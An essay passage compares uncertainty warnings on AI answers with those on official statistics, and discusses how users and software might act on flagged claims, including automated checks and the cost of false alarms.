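Readers of AI answers can also do more about a doubtful claim than readers of statistics can. They can often settle whether a factory opened in 2021 by finding one reliable page, but no amount of careful reading removes the sampling error from a county's poverty rate. A warning on an AI claim may therefore be more useful than one on a statistic, provided that the reader has a quick way to check.

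On the other hand, readers of AI answers are more isolated. Millions of people use the same consumer price index, so when economists noticed the missing October rents, their estimates of the error reached everyone who followed the business press. A chatbot usually writes its answer for one person. If that person ignores the mark, no specialist is likely to catch any error for them.

Most readers of AI answers also lack the skill and incentive that helped central bankers correct the inflation rate. People often ask a chatbot because they don't know the subject. Nearly all the NASA researchers had advanced degrees, but the study excluded anyone familiar with the papers it used. Participants also had little to gain from being right. The car buyers received a flat $5, and the NASA researchers were unpaid volunteers. A patient checking a dose has a much stronger reason to open the source, so the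 experiments may understate how carefully people check when an error would hurt them. But the everyday Google users, who chose their own questions, almost never opened the sources in the summary.

### When software acts on the marks

A program can apply the same rule to every mark, even when its user has little time. The car buyers who noticed a red measurement searched again, and an AI system could run that second search before showing the answer. A planner's spreadsheet could reject any figure marked "recalled" until somebody added a source. Developers can also give such rules to AI agents. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues told the main agent in the research system AI-Q not to use uncited information.

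Automatic checks also make it worthwhile to check claims that are less likely to be wrong. If a check costs 1 cent instead of 50, and an error would still cost $5, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 0.2 percent. A system could then check nearly every claim, and the marks would be more useful for deciding what to do afterwards, such as whether to search again, reword the claim or ask a person.

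When few claims in a report are unsupported, most flags can be false alarms, so deleting every flagged claim would often be a mistake. A human reviewer could instead check the flagged claims and keep the good ones. That would mean checking far fewer claims than the whole report contains, although some unsupported claims would get through.

Software can also act on doubt about a figure without showing users that doubt, much as the formula for US housing income limits spares officials from looking at margins of error. An AI system that replaced a doubtful figure would save its users the work of checking it. But if the replacement were also wrong, they would see an unmarked answer and have less reason to check it than if the original mark had stayed. The system should therefore mark the changed claim and keep the original figure and the reason for the change one click away.
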